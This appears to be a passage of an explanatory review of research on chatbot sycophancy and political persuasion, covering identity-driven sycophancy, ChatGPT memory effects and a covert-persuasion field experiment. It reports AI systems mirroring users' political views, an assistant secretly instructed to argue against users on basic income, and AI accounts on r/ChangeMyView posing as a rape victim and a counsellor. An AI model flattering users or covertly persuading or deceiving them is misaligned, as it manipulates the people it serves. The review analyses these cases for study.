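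Models that responded strongly to identity tended to respond weakly to stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would therefore miss Kimi's sycophancy altogether. Kimi's tendency to contradict users' stated opinions is also hard to explain with the simple theory that chatbots have learned to please people. Fu and colleagues think that identity works through a stereotype, with the model inferring what members of the group usually believe and moving its answer towards that belief.

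The identity condition still included some opinions. The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives mentions their support for Trump and their preference for military strength over diplomacy. The prompt also asked for an opinion and said the analysis was for a user with this background, so a model could reasonably treat it as a request to tailor its answer. Someone who mentions their party in passing might see a much smaller shift. However, the researchers tested only single replies and suspect that sycophancy would grow over a longer conversation.

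### Why the two signals add up to less than their sum

When a model received both an identity and an opinion, its answers shifted by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. The shifts from each signal alone would add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts.

Fu and colleagues did not test why this happens. One likely reason is that the signals overlap, so a conservative opinion adds little once the model has a description of a conservative user. Another is that the scale ends at +10, so an answer that already scores +8 can move only 2 points further right.

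Part of the shortfall arises because the averages count the size of each shift and ignore its direction. If identity alone moves an answer 4 points right and an opinion alone moves it 4 points left, the separate shifts add up to 8, but together they may cancel out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the combined shift was also smaller than the sum when identity and opinion moved answers in the same direction.

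The user's political identity sometimes affected the models' answers more than the opinion the user gave. When a "Committed Conservative" gave a left-leaning opinion, answers from Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both shifted almost 7 points to the right. But some of the opinions meant to conflict with the user's identity may not have done so. GPT-4.1 wrote them, and one published example, meant as a right-leaning argument from a left-wing user, ends by calling for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor".

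The judges also recorded how the answers favoured one side, using categories inspired by an OpenAI report on political bias. At baseline, 9% of answers left out one side's facts or arguments. This rose to 20% when the prompt included the user's identity, 28% when it included their opinion and 39% when it included both. An answer that follows the user's identity can therefore lean to one side while still looking fairly balanced.

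The direction of these shifts is more reliable than their size. In a check of 100 replies, the AI judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings. The judges could also overstate how far a reply leaned. They were supposed to reserve scores above 8 for replies that explicitly put right-leaning values first, but they gave +8.5 to Llama's reply, which suggested "a more balanced approach".

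Giving a model its own political persona changed the position it started from, but had almost no effect on how far a user could move it. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues' early chatbots were too accommodating even when told to disagree. The 13 models tested did not include Claude, Gemini or the main ChatGPT models, so the results don't show how much those products follow their users' views.

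### What a model can infer from ordinary conversations

Because most people don't begin a chat with a profile of their political group, Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each to GPT-4.1 Mini. Seventeen of the students were liberal, ten moderate and eleven conservative.

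The researchers then had GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 write political explanations with and without each student's conversation history. The students rated on a 4-point scale how closely each explanation reflected their own views. They also judged how well each model had inferred their politics, and 71% rated GPT-4.1 Mini at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude.

The history made explanations more like the student's views only when the model had inferred those views accurately. Ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when it had. Nobody randomly assigned how much students revealed, and students with strong, consistent opinions may have views that are easier to infer and may also recognise them more quickly in an answer. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study included only 38 people.

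The pattern was different for personal advice, where a short profile of the user, like those that chatbots' memory features produce, made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 33% more agreeable but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. A model can flatter users without knowing their politics, but it needs that information to mirror their political views.

### ChatGPT accounts before the 2026 midterms

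*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports what happened in people's own ChatGPT accounts. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, the team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party and voting plans, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

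Participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their ChatGPT accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. The extension sent each question twice with memory of past conversations turned on and twice with it off.

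Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory.

ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so some difference would appear even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted this ordinary variation:

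effect of memory = average difference between answers with and without memory − average difference between two answers without memory

For example, if answers with and without memory differed by 0.6 points, and two answers without memory differed by 0.5, memory would account for 0.1. The actual effect was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This shows that memory changed how far answers leaned, but not in which direction.

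A second calculation showed that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points by the same conversion, on a scale that spans 6 points. If the shift were equal for both parties, memory would put a Democrat's answer and a Republican's answer to the same question about 0.17 points further apart.

ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Both answers used memory, but two cases are too few to show that memory makes endorsements more likely.

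Individual answers could change much more than the average. With memory off, one Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the effect, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation.

Memory had its largest effect on answers about news. The effect seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab item also called *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

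The comparison may understate how much ChatGPT adapts to users, because even with memory off, a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location. The questions expressed no political opinion, so the results don't show what happens when users state one. But the shift isn't necessarily sycophancy. If a farmer has often asked ChatGPT about crop prices, an answer about a candidate's farm policy may be more useful to him, even if it happens to favour his party.

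The figures may still change. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), which Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reposted on 18 November, gives the same results and still describes the analysis as preliminary.

### What agreement does to users

The Princeton team measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on people's opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested that effect in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026) describes their design.

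In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Random assignment decided which version they talked to:

- an agreeing chatbot, told to validate the person's view of gun control
- a disagreeing chatbot, told to question that view and present other perspectives
- ordinary GPT-4o, which discussed gun control without extra instructions
- a comparison chatbot, which talked about cats and dogs

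Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's positions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeing chatbot made positions 2.28 points less extreme compared with the chat about pets, and Rathje and colleagues found that disagreement also lowered certainty. Both chatbots moved people in the direction of their arguments, which is further evidence that counterarguments don't usually backfire.

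Walter's study of aid to Ukraine compared the depolarising chatbot only with a validating one. Since agreement can harden views, the validating chatbot may explain part of the effect.

In a short conversation, ordinary GPT-4o did not make users' views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. A chatbot told to agree with users had a clear effect. The result for ordinary GPT-4o is somewhat reassuring about everyday use, but it comes from one model and one issue, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

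The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the third, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. To separate facts from validation, the researchers had some agreeing and disagreeing chatbots give facts, while others only validated or challenged the person.

When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to one that agreed with them ended up more extreme than people who talked to one that disagreed. Without facts, there was no difference. One-sided information therefore seems to harden opinions more than praise does. This makes the Princeton finding about emphasis more important, because an answer can be polite, accurate and free of endorsements and still give mostly one side's facts. But the slant that memory added was tiny, and nobody has tested whether a slant that small changes opinions.

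People enjoyed the agreeing chatbots more and chose them over the disagreeing ones. The enjoyment came mainly from validation, not from the facts. A company might therefore be able to give users facts from both sides while keeping much of what they like. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot similarly acknowledged people's views while arguing against them.

People saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. This perception may make disagreeing chatbots less influential, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made a chatbot less persuasive. But in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), an opposing chatbot shifted participants' opinions more than the other two types did, even though participants trusted it less and thought communication with it was worse. The bigger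 risk may be that people will avoid opposing chatbots when they have a choice.

### Reddit after the launch of ChatGPT

If chatbots reinforce their users' views, this might show up in what people write elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect in 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They concluded that ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 made discussion more polarised but less hostile.

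They compared the three months before the launch with the three months after it, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, is meant to remove seasonal patterns. To measure political slant, they counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans had used more often in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. Scores ran from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative).

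By this method, liberal authors became more liberal by 0.0030 and conservative authors more conservative by 0.0026. Wang and colleagues say this would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. The table uses their estimates to show the average slant in each period compared with autumn 2021, where a positive number means more conservative language.

| | Autumn 2021 | Winter 2021–22 | Autumn 2022 | Winter 2022–23, after the launch |
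|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal authors | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative authors | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

The slant of both groups barely changed after ChatGPT's launch. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier pattern rather than an absolute rise in polarisation, but they treat that earlier pattern as seasonal.

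A more likely explanation is the way they sorted authors. They classed people as liberal or conservative by their comments from 1 June to 1 December 2021, which includes all of autumn 2021. Someone with mixed views who happened to use a few Republican phrases that autumn would count as conservative, and their later comments would usually look more moderate. The same problem arises when researchers select people with extreme answers to a survey question.

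The 2021 figures therefore have a built-in shift towards the centre from early December, when the sorting period ended, while the 2022 figures don't because both periods came long after the sorting. Subtracting the 2021 change from the 2022 change makes it look as though something polarised authors at the end of November 2022.

This would also explain why the effect appeared immediately after the launch, and why it was about four times larger among people who rarely commented, since sorting based on only a few comments depends more on chance. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that these people relied more on ChatGPT, because their comments became relatively longer and more predictable. But the length of their comments hardly changed after the launch either, and this difference also comes from the year before.

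The researchers tried earlier launch dates to check whether events such as the midterm elections had caused the effect, and found no polarisation. These tests don't remove the sorting problem, which the researchers could address by classifying authors only by what they wrote before September 2021.

It is also unclear which comments ChatGPT helped to write. The researchers had no record of its use, so they relied on software that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. The average estimate was only 29%, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. They treated the 30% of comments that scored lowest as AI-assisted.

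Replies in this group moved more towards the political slant of the post they answered, which Wang and colleagues interpret as sycophancy. But these replies were also longer, so they had more room to repeat the post's vocabulary. The measure also doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement. For example, someone who writes that "voter ID laws" are unjust uses a Republican phrase to reject a Republican policy.

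The fall in hostility doesn't depend on the sorting in the same way, and it happened after the launch. It was small, about 0.004 on a measure with a standard deviation of 0.121, or roughly 0.03 SD. The midterm elections are an obvious alternative explanation. Autumn 2022, unlike autumn 2021, included the end of a national campaign, so people may have calmed down after the vote.

Hostility also fell in comments that the software classed as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments encouraged other people to be polite, but the end of the campaign could also explain the fall. Milder language also doesn't show that people felt warmer towards the other party. Conservatives became slightly less hostile to both sides, by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and 0.0055 in replies to liberals.

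## June to November 2026: how much argument reaches people in ordinary use

Unlike the Princeton and Reddit researchers, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, so they could see both the conversations and the changes in opinion. They wanted to know how much an everyday assistant can shift its users' views by quietly arguing against them, and how often it has an opportunity to do so.

### Four ordinary weeks, then eight with hidden arguments

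In June and July 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The assistant could search the web, write code and take voice input, much like ChatGPT. It ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used a chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences so the assistant would feel familiar.

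Participants had four weeks to get used to the assistant. The researchers paid them to use it for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale. Random assignment then put 3,160 active users into three groups:

| Group | People | Assistant for the next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view of basic income when the subject could arise naturally | Impressions of autumn |
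| Open | 632 | Ordinary | An open attempt to change the user's view of basic income |
| Comparison | 1,106 | Ordinary | Impressions of autumn |

The eight weeks ran from 5 August to 28 September, and everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The covert assistant had instructions to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. Once per conversation at most, it could then explain basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". In an invented example, a supporter of basic income asks how to budget after losing a job. The assistant helps with the budget, then remarks that some people propose a basic income, but that it would be expensive and would also pay people who don't need it. If an opponent asked the same question, the assistant would say that a regular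 payment makes losing a job less frightening.

The assistant had a good chance of success with basic income, because few Americans have firm views on it and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have supported similar ideas. Basic income is also relevant to many everyday questions.

In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat inside the survey, and answered the questions again. The first answers show the effect of the eight weeks, and the second show the effect of the open conversation.

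### How often the topic came up

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic at least once. Without the additions, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

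People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. Some of these mentions were hardly arguments. When the assistant was supposed to oppose basic income, it often began with the policy's benefits and then expressed some doubt. On average, the assistant clearly argued its side in little more than one conversation per person.

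Most political topics would have given the chatbot even fewer chances to argue. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. At 65 conversations per person over eight weeks, fewer than three people in a hundred would raise abortion.

### A small effect and a large one

The table shows how far people moved towards the side the assistant argued for.

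| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Velez and colleagues turned a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month into a yes-or-no item, as if it were a ballot proposal. They counted support as a vote in favour, and opposition or a neutral answer as a vote against. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. They also asked about basic income every week, and found no significant effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

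The result is useful evidence about backfire because it comes from two months of fairly ordinary use instead of a single sitting. People hardly changed their views, and the confidence interval nearly rules out an average shift away from the assistant's arguments.

### How much of the difference low exposure explains

Dividing the average effect by the share of people who met the topic gives a rough figure for those people alone:

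effect per exposed person ≈ 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

This estimate assumes that the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never heard the assistant argue its side. The researchers' own estimate of 0.068 SD, which counts only people who did, makes the same assumption. The assumption is plausible, since the assistant otherwise behaved normally.

By either estimate, the effect on people who were reached was less than a fifth of the 0.36 SD effect of one open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference, because the assistant's effect would still have been small if it had raised basic income with everyone.

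Brevity probably explains more. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one, so two covert mentions in eight weeks add up to about half of what people read in a single open chat. The covert mentions also came during conversations about something else, so people had little reason to think about them or reply.

An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. In July the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. Hidden instructions told it to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, while others got a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. This persuasion was also covert, but participants were there to discuss the topic, and the effect was five times as large as the one for basic income.

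Timing may also matter, because people answered questions about basic income immediately after the open conversation but days or weeks after most of the covert remarks. The social media effect fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would fall to about 0.13 to 0.15 SD, which is roughly twice, rather than five times, the covert effect on people who were reached.

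The researchers cancelled the second final survey, which would have tested this. There is a hint that the covert effect fades. It was 0.099 SD, almost three times the overall figure, among people who had a conversation suited to the topic in the 24 hours before the survey. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and people who happened to discuss money that day may differ from the others.

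It is less clear whether a larger number of covert remarks would have persuaded people more. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would offer. The third of people with the most predicted openings later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. The first group was no more persuaded than the second. Repetition may add nothing, but the test was too imprecise to show that. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 SD, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

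### What the experiment leaves open about the parties

Velez and colleagues measured people's opinions of one policy, basic income, not the distance between Democrats and Republicans or how they felt about each other. Their closest evidence on polarisation is a comparison of people who had initially opposed basic income with those who had supported it. After eight weeks of covert argument, opponents had moved 0.057 SD towards it and supporters 0.022 SD away from it, leaving the two groups about 0.08 SD closer together. The open conversation moved opponents 0.22 SD towards it and supporters 0.42 SD away from it, which would bring them 0.64 SD closer.

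Velez and colleagues discuss the results by these camps, which reflect people's earlier view of basic income, and not by party. The experiment was badly suited to comparing the parties because 52% of participants were registered Democrats and only 16% were registered Republicans. An estimate for Republicans alone would have had a margin of error of roughly ±0.09 SD, more than twice the size of the overall effect.

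The choice of issue also limits the conclusions. Because basic income has little prominence and some appeal in both parties, Velez and colleagues expect covert arguments to work even less well on divisive issues or in a major election, where people would have firmer opinions and know where their party stands. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade, which made chatbots more effective in the British experiments, or tell it to bring up politics more often.

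But users may notice. Even the restrained assistant in this experiment left people 0.13 SD more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased. After the open conversation, these differences were 1.55 and 1.28 SD. People with the restrained assistant used it as much as the comparison group did, perhaps because they were being paid, but were 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

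The disagreement was also hidden and brief, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an assistant openly offered to challenge its users. Regular, open argument might have a much larger effect, provided people wanted it.

### Whether people would choose a chatbot that disagrees

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans tried three kinds of chatbot and chose between them. Each person described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had three exchanges with each chatbot. One chatbot agreed with them, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned their views and offered counterarguments. The chatbots appeared only as Models A, B and C, in random order.

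More than half of people (54.6%) said they would most like to keep talking to the agreeable chatbot. About 33% would have chosen it if people had no preference among the three. The published test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20%, so at least a fifth of people chose the one that challenged them.

People who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective.

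The experiment was about personal problems, not politics. Someone who has just described a painful argument with a sister may want comfort that someone asking about tariffs doesn't. The challenging chatbot might do better with people discussing politics if they care more about objectivity, but Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeing chatbots in political conversations too, and saw disagreeing ones as biased. The reputation for objectivity that attracted some people to the challenging chatbot may therefore not carry over to politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants also became less willing to have ChatGPT challenge their opinions after reading that it favoured the other party.

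People will put up with a challenging chatbot if they are paid. In a three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned each person one of the same three kinds of chatbot for 12 conversations. About 84% completed all 12, and dropout did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Unpaid users can switch to another product, so a company that made disagreement the default might lose them.

Velez and colleagues found another sign of this commercial cost. They took 437 messages that had led the covert assistant to mention basic income, and generated new replies to them from a version instructed to persuade openly. A program trained to predict which answers people like rated the covert replies 0.41 SD higher. No human judged these replies, but the same sort of program helps train commercial chatbots.

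### Whether attention is the real limit

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that persuasiveness is the "easy" part. Getting people's attention is harder, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still (Simon 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*). Experiments skip the problem of getting attention because researchers pay people to listen.

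Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional methods. A chatbot can produce arguments for almost nothing, but the saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar argument about the midterm elections in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. A few campaigns had chatbots exchange text messages with voters. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 longer exchanges. If we generously assume that everyone who replied was as easy to persuade as the people in the open conversation about basic income, a 21-point shift among those 1,700 people would produce about 360 new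 supporters, or 0.36% of the voters contacted.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. He reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An advertisement made with AI is also very different from a conversation with a chatbot.

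Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for these experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That doesn't fit Velez and Liu's results, in which a civil rebuttal softened even strongly held opinions. Attention better explains the gap between experiments and elections.

Getting people's attention is not a problem on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Researchers from Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o there. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. Nobody was paid to take part, so persuasion by AI can work outside a survey.

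But the accounts also lied. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so the result doesn't show what honest arguments would have done. The forum is also unusual because its users come looking for disagreement. Linch still concludes that the real-world reach and effects of AI persuasion look much smaller than the laboratory results suggest.

### Whether habits will change

The attention argument is based on how people use chatbots now, and those habits may change. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that they will change little, at least for politics, and that AI will reinforce existing patterns, such as most people following political news only lightly.

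Figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, show how quickly use can rise around an election. A week of American conversations from late September, described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), and the figures for Election Day in Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) compare as follows:

| Share of US conversations with Claude | Late September | Election Day |
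|---|---|---|
| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |

Conversations about elections became about ten times as common, although a single day is weak evidence about the rest of the year. In September, requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up only 0.01% of conversations.

A small share of conversations can still reach many people. In the basic income experiment, mentions in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of users in eight weeks. If political conversations are spread similarly across users, a topic that takes up 5.75% of conversations could come up at least once with most daily chatbot users. A company that wanted to slant answers, or to include the other side's arguments, would not have to raise the subject itself.

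Velez and colleagues doubt that this would achieve much, because people who bring up politics are likely to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. Their results only weakly support this. The covert effect was no smaller among people who began with stronger views on basic income. The open conversation had a somewhat smaller effect on these people, but only in some versions of the analysis. In Velez and Liu's third experiment, politically knowledgeable people softened their views more than others.

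Chatbots may have more influence on choices that voters know little about. According to Anthropic, most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. Ballot measures have no party label on the ballot, and the students in Cohen's study paid more attention to the content of a welfare policy when they didn't know which party supported it. A chatbot's reasons could therefore count for more on ballot measures than in a Senate race, where the ballot provides the party cue.
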